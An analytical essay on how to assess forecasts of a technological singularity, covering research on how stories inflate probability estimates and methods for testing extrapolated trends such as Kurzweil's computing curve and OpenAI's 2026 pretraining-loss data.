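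Linda's case depends on how well a person fits a stereotype. Singularity stories depend more on cause and effect, which Tversky and Kahneman tested in a separate problem. They described a man under police investigation and had students rank what the police might conclude. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23 per cent ranked this above his being a drug addict. When a motive was added, that he wanted to stop the employee talking to the police, the figure was 50 per cent, although the motive rules out killings for any other reason. In similar problems, adding a cause tended to raise the estimate when the cause explained the outcome well, seemed fairly likely, and wasn't the first thing to come to mind. A well-researched scenario about AI will often meet all three conditions.

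Professional forecasters also judged a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric means were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. Students made a similar error, giving a probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and 3.1 per cent to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

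No individual forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. The experiment also doesn't show which average was wrong. The mention of Poland may have made 0.47 per cent too high, or the forecasters who read only about the suspension may never have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14 per cent was too low and the scenario would have helped them. Either way, the wording changed the estimates when the evidence was the same. Both figures are also tiny, so it would be rash to assume that a story triples an estimate that starts at 30 per cent.

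A large replication found the conjunction fallacy with one character but not with another. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Critics of the original work had suggested that people read "and" as adding two groups together, as in "friends and colleagues", so the researchers gave another group the wording "bank tellers and are feminists". The average barely changed, at 19.6. But the effect did not appear with a second character, a bohemian college dropout called James. People estimated that 18.4 in 100 men like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists. The fallacy therefore depends on the content of the story, and an assessor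 can't assume that a particular story has inflated a particular estimate.

### Absorption in a story

Psychologists call deep absorption in a story "transportation". In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) had 97 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a small girl to death in a shopping mall, then asked how absorbed they had been and about beliefs the story implied. The half who reported more absorption thought such violence was more common, scoring 11.4 against 10.3 on an index made from two eight-point questions. Students' beliefs were almost the same whether the account was presented as a newspaper report or as a short story from a fiction magazine.

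In that experiment, Green and Brock only measured absorption, so the result might reflect the kind of person who gets absorbed. In a later experiment with 258 participants, they changed absorption directly by telling some readers to look for words that a fourth-grader might not understand. These readers were less absorbed, and their beliefs matched the story less. According to a review by Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, such instructions can lower absorption but have not raised it above its usual level.

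Forecasters who publish a scenario often add that it is only one possibility, but research suggests that this warning may do little to limit the scenario's influence on readers. Green and Appel describe an experiment in which researchers told people that a story about a school dropout was not a typical case, yet the story still shifted their beliefs about why students drop out. In another experiment, readers learned afterwards that a story was false, in some cases because its author had deceived them, but it had still changed their attitudes.

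On average, stories have only a small effect on beliefs. Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021), in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects*, cite a pooled analysis in which stories had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched them, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation between people. They also gave different groups of Americans the same story about two working parents who struggle to find childcare. A large national sample found it less absorbing than a plain argument for the same policies, while people recruited on a crowdsourcing site found it more absorbing.

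Other replications have also had conflicting results. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* reports that in three exact repeats of an earlier experiment, students again accepted unsupported claims that characters made in conversation. But *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports that an *X-Files* episode about a conspiracy did not increase British or Belgian viewers' belief in conspiracies. Stories seem to shift some beliefs in some readers, usually by a little. These experiments were about crime, childcare and conspiracies, so applying them to forecasts of technology is an inference.

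### Good stories and fictional evidence

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave a philosophical argument for what he called good-story bias. People get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, he reasoned, so the futures that feel realistic to them tend to be those that make good plots. They have often seen heroes fight off robots but have hardly ever watched a film in which humanity dies out without warning. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, uses sudden extinction as its example of a future that people may underrate because it is boring.

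Good-story bias can make an estimate too low as well as too high, because people may underrate outcomes that would make a dull film. AI progress might slow for ten years because power stations take so long to build, or an intelligence explosion might consist of falling costs in a few companies' accounts. *Cognitive biases*, a paper on how people judge global risks, adds that past experience of small hazards tends to set an upper limit on the dangers people expect. Someone who marks down every dramatic forecast may underestimate large dangers in the same way.

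In a 2007 essay on what he called generalizing from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky argued that events in a novel happen because the author chose them, so even a hundred films about robot uprisings are not a sample of real events. This is close to a point of logic. He also argued that fiction does harm even when nobody believes it. If someone opens a discussion of AI with *The Terminator*, the others may argue about how far reality will differ from the film instead of starting from what they know about AI. This second claim is about psychology, and it resembles anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls later estimates towards itself. Many experiments have found anchoring with numbers, but they only indirectly support a claim about films.

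### Fiction in the history of the idea

Vinge presented the singularity both in fiction and as a forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter on Kurzweil and his forerunners, recounts that the characters in Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* wake in the far future to find that civilisation has vanished, probably through a singularity. In an afterword, he told readers that he meant the idea seriously, and contrasted the religious excitement about the year 2000 with the "objective evidence" for a singularity. That evidence has to come from outside the novel. His 1993 paper based its forecast largely on a hardware trend, but it also cited a short story by Greg Bear as an example of a change that takes only hours. The story illustrates that claim without providing evidence for it.

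Fiction also tends to leave out how a machine becomes intelligent, which is the step a forecaster most needs to explain. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, an essay that attacks the singularity as a myth, notes this omission. Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names* spends pages on a battle with an AI but only a few paragraphs on its origin as a leftover piece of a cancelled security program. In the first *Terminator* film, the military system Skynet simply "got smart". Readers who know this step only from such stories may accept it easily because they have never seen it explained.

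In Good's case, forecasting influenced fiction, although stories about machines that outgrow their makers are older than his work. In 1962 he edited an anthology of "partly-baked ideas", with contributions from the novelists Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov. In it he wrote that a computer able to design a better computer would probably exist by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Three years later he published his paper on ultraintelligent machines, in which he set a deadline at the end of the century. Stanley Kubrick then consulted him for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and in the accompanying novel Clarke credited Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the discovery that led to the ship's computer, HAL. The anthology does show some good-story bias. Good told its readers, "It is often better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right,"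 which is bad advice for a forecaster, though it may be sensible for an anthology of speculations.

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will bring much longer lives, freedom from work, gratification of their desires, and power over others. They fear losing their humanity, becoming obsolete, growing alienated from one another, and facing an uprising. When Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan surveyed 1,078 British adults, only two of the eight ideas, easier lives and longer ones, caused more excitement than concern. The survey doesn't show that the stories caused these attitudes, since people might fear obsolescence without having read about robots. The list is still useful to an assessor because a forecast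 that closely matches one of the eight ideas will seem familiar to most readers, and that familiarity is little evidence of whether it is true.

### The comparison with religion

Critics often describe belief in the singularity as a religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci compared the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. He found that both describe a flawed world about to give way to a perfect one, where people leave their mortal bodies for better ones. *Software Immortals* (2012), by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, likens the hope of living on as software to older beliefs in the supernatural. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) divides the pattern into six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when everything is at stake, a rescue, and utopia. In the AI version,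 mass unemployment is the suffering, and the researchers who make superintelligence safe are the rescuers.

These critics can cite much of what Kurzweil himself has said and done. Fisher and Severini note that he calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", and that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he keeps 50 boxes of his father's belongings, hopes that an AI system will use them to recreate his father, and traces his interest in future technology to his father's death.

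An idea's origin doesn't make it false. Kurzweil's grief is a good reason to check his calculations, but it doesn't determine whether they are correct. His talk of destiny is a more serious weakness, because someone who sees an outcome as the purpose of history has no reason to say what could prevent it.

The six stages also fit real events. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. A hole appeared over Antarctica, scientists and diplomats responded with a treaty, and the layer is now slowly recovering. The story has the corrupt present, the prophecy, the suffering, the danger, the rescue and something like the happy ending, and the chemists were right. Because the pattern fits true warnings as well as false ones, it can't be used to tell them apart. The resemblance therefore doesn't support Thelot's conclusion that the warnings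 about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

Thelot's stronger evidence is a list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected an apocalypse. The list shows that people predict the end of the world easily and with great confidence. But most of the predictions came from religious belief, so their failure is a poor guide to forecasts based on measurements of computers. Only survivors can compile such a list, so it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction. This limitation doesn't apply to Kurzweil's forecast, because many people would survive his singularity and could record it.

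### Expectations as fiction

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert argued that economies depend on "fictional expectations". Nobody can calculate the returns on a technology that doesn't exist yet, so investors settle on a picture of the future and act as if it were true. Beckert thought capitalism could not work without such pictures, and he didn't use "fictional" to mean false. On his account, a singularity forecast can help a company raise money whether or not it is accurate, so an assessor has reason to ask who gains when people believe it.

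A pension fund that assumes steady growth for the next thirty years is also relying on a fictional expectation, so that label isn't a reason to doubt singularity forecasts in particular. Such expectations can also help bring about what they predict. If investors pay for data centres because they expect powerful AI, it may arrive sooner. Fisher and Severini make the related point that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. But paying for more chips and researchers can't stop new ideas from getting harder to find, which limits the effect.

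Calling the singularity science fiction affects how readers see the forecast but doesn't refute it. *The End Is A.I.*, for example, calls the singularity a belief system based on science fiction, and describes the missing account of how machines would become intelligent as "faith". Novelists described Moon landings long before they happened, but they also described time machines, which nobody has built.

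The essay also contains real arguments, which should be assessed separately. One is that earlier researchers set deadlines for human-level AI that passed without it. Another is that engineers were building better specialised systems and not moving towards general ones, since the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* could not play chess. Unlike the label "science fiction", this second argument was a claim about technology that evidence could contradict. It is now out of date, because a single model can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems.

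### What scenarios are good for

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and help to set limits on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate that probability.

Writing a scenario also exposes hidden assumptions. A forecaster who describes the change month by month, as in the AI 2027 scenario, has to decide how many chips a company owns and how the government responds, so readers can point to the step they reject. They would find very little to dispute in a general claim that AI will change everything by 2035.

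The best defence of singularity forecasts against the conjunction argument is that several routes may lead to the same outcome. A story with five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, has a 33 per cent chance of coming true. If three independent stories with that chance lead to the same outcome, the chance that at least one comes true is about 70 per cent. Five independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give 41 per cent, which is still more than the single persuasive story. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who rely on scenarios tend to underrate outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways.

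The routes have to be independent, however, and in AI they seldom are. Most depend on continued growth in computing power, for example. If the three stories share their first four steps and differ only in the fifth, the combined chance is 41 per cent instead of 70. Vinge's three routes to the singularity overlap in this way, because one of them, competition, mainly gives people a reason to pursue the other two.

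Sceptics can also misuse the multiplication of probabilities. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which almost anything can be made to look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and ignoring what success at each would reveal about the next. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the later ones should go up.

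### Checking a story's effect on an estimate

An assessor should write down a probability for the outcome alone before reading the scenario, because that first estimate is hard to recover afterwards. The assessor should then list the events that must all happen for the story to come true. Not every sentence in a story describes such an event. In an appendix to *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gives an eleven-link argument that competition among machine minds might eliminate everything people value, and calls it "a suggestive narrative". Giving each of the eleven links a probability of 80 per cent would put the whole argument at 9 per cent. But some of the links are facts about biology, and one is a distinction between two senses of a word. On a rough count, only four are uncertain events, and four steps at 80 per cent give 41 per cent.

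The assessor then estimates the probability of each event in the story, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of that particular story, and the assessor has to add the chance of reaching the same outcome by other routes. If the total is far from the assessor's first estimate for the outcome alone, at least one of the numbers is wrong. It could well be the first estimate, because the assessor made it before thinking of some of the routes.

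The last step is to write an equally detailed rival story with a different ending. A rival to the five-step story above might begin with AI systems taking over most research in 2029, though each experiment still needs weeks on scarce chips. A heatwave in 2031 forces data centres to ration power. After an accident, regulators demand months of testing before each release, and in 2035 the economy is growing at 4 per cent a year. This story also has many steps and a low probability.

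If the assessor lowers the estimate for the original outcome after reading the rival, they should try to identify why. The limit on experiments is a real consideration, and if the assessor had overlooked it, the new estimate is better. If the heatwave was just easy to picture, the old estimate should stand. A team can measure the effect more directly by copying the Istanbul experiment, with half of its members estimating the bare outcome and the other half estimating the full story. If the full story gets the higher average, at least one of the two averages is wrong.

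## Testing a trend and its extrapolation

A measured trend is the easiest part of a singularity forecast to check, since anyone can look up the numbers and redo the fit. A close fit to past data doesn't settle much, though. A fuller check has five steps:

1. Choose the series, and fix what it measures and in which units.
2. Find out who picked the data points, and how.
3. Fit several kinds of growth curve and compare them.
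4. Refit the curves without the most recent years, then see how well they predict those years.
5. Ask whether the measured quantity has much to do with the claim.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a good case to practise on. In the law's full form, Kurzweil claims that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, that engineers switch to a new technology when the old one nears its limit, and that the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. He supports the law with two charts, one showing how much computing a thousand dollars has bought since 1900 and the other showing milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer.

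### Choosing a series and checking its points

The price-performance of computing, meaning calculations per second per thousand dollars, is a sensible series to test because it has units and people who disagree with Kurzweil can measure it. Anyone measuring it still has to choose what counts as a calculation, because modern chips can do far more 4-bit operations per second than the more precise 32-bit ones.

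Kurzweil's computing chart runs from electromechanical tabulators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He concluded from it that price-performance doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end. The economist William Nordhaus compiled a similar series for *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), but he described a major break around the Second World War. A steadily steepening curve and two straight lines joined at a bend can both fit the same data closely, but only the curve implies that doubling times will keep shrinking.

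The milestone chart is much weaker. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, and the points fall near a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kurzweil expected critics to accuse him of picking convenient milestones, so he used fifteen lists from other sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Modis, who had assembled many of those lists, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that such data depend heavily on subjective judgement. Nobody has a unit for measuring a milestone's importance or a rule for deciding when two events count as one.

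Using fifteen lists helps if their compilers made unrelated mistakes, but they probably shared a bias towards recent events, which people remember in more detail. Suppose someone lists the most important development of the last ten years, then of the last hundred, thousand and ten thousand. The gaps between these developments will shrink roughly tenfold at each step towards the present, and the line on Kurzweil's chart will run straight towards the date the list was written, whether that was 1900 or today.

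This bias can't explain all of the apparent acceleration. All life was single-celled for a very long time, and stone tools changed more slowly than telephones have. The acceleration is real over very long periods, but the chart can't be used to date events in the coming decades.

A different list can also reverse the result. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted the innovations in a reference history of science and technology, divided the count by world population, and found that the rate peaked in 1873. Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary, which is a fair complaint but also applies to his own milestones.

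### Comparing growth curves

Three curves cover most singularity forecasts. In each, A is the measured quantity, A₀ is its value at the start, and t is time.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate k:

dA/dt = kA, so A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

The doubling time is ln 2 / k, and it never changes.

Logistic growth starts at almost the same percentage rate, r, but slows as A approaches a ceiling K:

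dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K), so A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the midpoint, when A has reached half the ceiling and is rising fastest.

Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with size:

dA/dt = kA^p, with the growth exponent p above 1

To find out when it reaches infinity, divide both sides by A^p and integrate from the start:

(A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (p − 1) = kt

Since p is above 1, the power 1 − p is negative, so A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows without limit. Setting it to zero gives the blow-up date:

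t* = A₀^(1−p) / ((p − 1)k)

This becomes simpler if g stands for the percentage growth rate at the start, which is kA₀^(p−1). Then t* = 1 / ((p − 1)g). If something is growing at 2 per cent a year and p is 2, the curve reaches infinity in 50 years. With p at 1.5 it takes 100 years, and with p at 1.1 it takes 500. At exactly 1 the curve is an ordinary exponential and never gets there. The date therefore depends enormously on an exponent that data rarely determine to within a few tenths. (The 1960 fit to world population that gave a date in November 2026 used a curve of this family.)

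The opposite difficulty is that early data can't reveal a ceiling. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of a thousand, and one has a ceiling of a million.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
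| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

When a logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it falls short of the matching exponential by almost exactly the same percentage. At 1 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 1 per cent, which is too small to see in most real data. If measurements are accurate to about 10 per cent, nobody could detect the lower ceiling before roughly the seventh year, or the higher one even after fifteen years. So a forecaster who says "the data show no sign of slowing" may be right even when the midpoint is only three years away.

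This is a problem for sceptics as well. Anyone who fits a logistic curve to early-stage data will get an estimate of the ceiling, but it will be close to meaningless.

### Do S-curves add up to an exponential?

Whether successive S-curves add up to an exponential, as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns requires, depends on their sizes and timing. If a new technology arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times the previous one, the total grows exponentially, with small wobbles. But if each technology adds the same amount as the last, the total rises in a straight line, and if the waits get longer, the growth rate falls even when the ceilings keep multiplying. The law is therefore a claim about how large later technologies will be and how soon they will arrive. No amount of data about today's chips can show whether a successor is coming, just as data about vacuum tubes would not have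 shown that transistors were.

Modis condensed his lists into 28 milestones covering history as a whole and fitted a logistic curve (an S-curve) to them. He concluded that the world is near the curve's midpoint, so change is now about as fast as it will ever be. But his data have the same bias towards recent events, which makes the milestones cluster near the present. Fitting a curve to that cluster can produce either a blow-up date or a midpoint, depending on the equation chosen.

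The most thorough recent attempt to add up S-curves comes from Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* They modelled the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 as a sum of logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI research. For all systems together they used three waves:

| Wave | Midpoint | Systems added at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
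| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 |

They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024, that the current wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The end date is, by convention, the point at which the third curve has covered about 97 per cent of the distance to its ceiling.

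Jin and colleagues compared models using several scores, including the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a closer fit but adds a penalty for every extra parameter. The sum of logistic curves scored 168.55 and the plain exponential 443.68, so a single exponential is clearly a bad description of these counts. The log-periodic power law, a formula best known from research on financial bubbles, came second with 168.88. In this model, growth runs up to a breaking point at a finite date. Statisticians treat a gap as small as the one between the top two scores as no evidence either way, so the AIC, the main test that accounts for complexity, doesn't favour the model with no singularity over the one built around a singularity. The logistic model does have some advantage in average percentage error, at 3 per cent against 15 per cent.

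The parameters also fit Kurzweil's law surprisingly well. The second ceiling is about four times the first, and its midpoint comes 36 years later. The third is about 26 times the second and comes 31 years later. Together, these successive S-curves grow faster than an exponential. The model levels off because its formula has only three terms. The levelling off is therefore an assumption about the future, which Jin and colleagues state openly, rather than a finding.

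### Testing on years left out of the fit

A model with enough parameters will fit almost anything, so a better test is whether it predicts data not used in the fit. A forecaster can leave out the last five or ten years of the series when fitting the model, then compare its predictions with the data for those years. An old forecast is a better test still, because nobody could have seen the later data when it was made.

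Jin and colleagues' "cross-validation" consists of fitting similar curves to other series: AI papers from 2008 to 2023, the number of transistors on graphics chips, and the number of internet users. Agreement between the series is some reassurance, although papers and famous systems come from the same boom, but it doesn't test prediction. Judging by their own parameters, a forecaster in 2000 would probably have seen two waves and expected the total to level off somewhere near 80, because the third curve had contributed only about six systems by then. By 2023 the fitted total was about 770.

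Kurzweil's computing forecast can be properly tested because he published it in 2005, well before the outcome was known. He expected a thousand dollars to buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. That year, Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card went on sale for $699 and did about 30 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. This is about 4 × 10¹³ per thousand dollars, less than 1/200 of the forecast. The gap is smaller if less precise operations are counted. Nvidia advertised the RTX 5090, a $1,999 card from 2025, at about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second. Even on this most generous count, a thousand dollars bought only about a sixth of the forecast amount, five years late.

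The predicted rate of improvement was also wrong. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu measured 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years. Kurzweil estimates a faster rate in his 2024 book, where a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, or a doubling about every 16 months. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000 by 2023. By either measure, doubling times did not keep shrinking, so the ever-steepening curve failed to predict the years after the fit, and a constant exponential did much better.

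If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years from the level of the 2020 graphics card, a thousand dollars would buy about 4 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2045, far below Kurzweil's threshold of 10²⁶.

Yet AI has advanced at least as fast as he expected, because developers spent vastly more on computing and learned to use it better. Price-performance was well measured, but much of what made machines capable came from factors it didn't include.

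The 2025 multi-logistic model has a similar weakness. Its 2024 peak was in the number of notable systems and papers, while later measurements of what the systems can do show progress accelerating. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and the best score on it has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

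This doesn't strictly refute the model, because growth in the number of systems could slow while each one gets better faster. But Jin and colleagues draw conclusions about AI's progress and the singularity, and those look wrong. They could reply that the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 are the fundamental breakthrough they allowed for, but this would save the forecast only by making it nearly impossible to disprove.

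The units of a capability index come from a statistical model, so calling progress "twice as fast" means treating a rise from 130 to 140 as equal to a rise from 140 to 150. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared candidate curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four capability measures showed an acceleration, but a single straight line did best on the fourth, which was built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't concentrated on working under those conditions, so the acceleration may be partly confined to the skills that companies train for.

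### Does the measured quantity bear on the claim?

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving but denied that this would produce a singularity. They thought that human-level software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. Their main argument was the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to make the next advance, so progress in understanding slows down, while Kurzweil's forecast requires it to speed up.

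Kurzweil replied within days. To show that software improves too, he cited a government report on one optimisation problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complex, since the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only some of those specify the brain.

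The first reply shows that software can improve faster than hardware, though it rests on a single problem where progress happened to be fast. The second is weaker, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The dispute over the brain turned out to matter little, because developers built today's language models without a theory of cognition, which neither side had expected. The complexity brake still applies in a more general form, the finding that new ideas take more and more researchers to discover. Whether automated researchers could overcome this depends on how they would speed up discovery, which can't be determined by extrapolating a trend.

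Economists also object that a sector that improves very fast can have little effect on the whole economy if people spend a shrinking share of their money on it. Suppose computing improves by 50 per cent a year and makes up 5 per cent of the economy, while everything else improves by 1 per cent. Overall growth is about 3.5 per cent. If computing gets so cheap that its share drops to 1 per cent, growth falls to about 1.5 per cent, even though computing still improves by 50 per cent a year. Rapid progress in computing lifts overall growth only if cheap computing can replace the parts of the economy that improve slowly, above all human labour.

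Nordhaus turned this into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. In his model an economic singularity occurs if information and the machines that process it substitute easily enough for everything else. Capital then takes nearly all income and growth keeps accelerating. The approach of such an event ought to leave traces in ordinary statistics years beforehand, so he looked for them:

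- whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper
- whether productivity growth is speeding up
- whether capital is taking a growing share of national income
- whether the stock of capital is growing faster relative to output
- whether the prices of capital goods are falling faster
- whether information equipment and software make up a growing share of capital
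- whether wages are rising faster, as they would for a time in his model

Two of the seven tests, capital's share of income and the share of information capital, supported the singularity hypothesis. Even those two measures were changing so slowly that extrapolating them put the singularity about a century away. Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

Nordhaus's tests are probably the best of their kind, because they could also have counted against sceptics, who would have had to explain the results if five had passed. The two passes are weak evidence, since capital's share can rise for unrelated reasons such as expensive housing or a few firms' market power. The failures are limited evidence too, because the data end before language models came into wide use, and national accounts would be among the last places to show an intelligence explosion that began inside a few AI companies. The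 tests are good evidence that cheaper computing was not transforming the economy up to about 2020, but much weaker evidence about an event with a different cause.

### A live case: the bend in OpenAI's loss curve

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added a new trend to the debate by publishing the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how poorly it predicts, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving famous open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens,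 and the later model's to choosing among about 2.1.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the same data, meeting in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This series is better than most because OpenAI tested all 13 models on one fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. However, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the published figures may not correct for the switch. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the later models look worse than they are and some early progress is hidden. If the loss was really falling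 by 0.04 a year before 2026, the speed-up would be about fourfold, not sevenfold. Measuring loss per byte of text would settle this.

The multiple is also large partly because the starting rate was low. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's own range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its earlier decline had not flattened out as OpenAI's had.

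That flat stretch suggests a mundane explanation for the bend. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. On this account, the bend reflects OpenAI catching up and should fade once the backlog is gone. OpenAI similarly credits the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to AI automating the work, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

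Bends in a trend line can also mislead when the line combines several companies' results. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress at the leading edge of AI capability seemed to speed up in 2024 and again in late 2025. Taken separately, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. The second acceleration could be the result of Anthropic adopting the method OpenAI had adopted earlier, which would be much less alarming than two rounds of acceleration in a row.

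A few more releases should show which of the two lines is closer. OpenAI expects new and transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the new slope would reach that range in about five or six months, and the old one in roughly three to four years. Results from 2027 would be stronger evidence if OpenAI also published how much computing each model used. If the loss kept falling quickly while the amount of computing stayed the same, the fall would be hard to explain as catching up. If it fell only when models used more computing, the trend could continue only while there was enough money and electricity to keep adding more.

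Data could run short too. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small-scale experiment in which they trained models using public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large models depend on data to the same extent, progress will slow unless companies can manufacture good text. But Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which can absorb more poor text, and they found no particular sign that good text is running short.

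The straight-line trend can't last. Falling by 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in just under five years, and zero would mean predicting OpenAI's code perfectly. The true floor is higher, and nobody knows where it is. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, and 71 per cent if it is 0.7. This is the ceiling problem in reverse, but OpenAI also expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a slowing curve wouldn't necessarily mean slowing progress.

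Finally, a lower loss doesn't translate neatly into capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site that published IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

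| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss, and the model with the lowest loss came third. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply, but according to Techkoll neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a matching break. Three METR researchers suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use a longer written answer and that this skill raises benchmark scores independently of loss.

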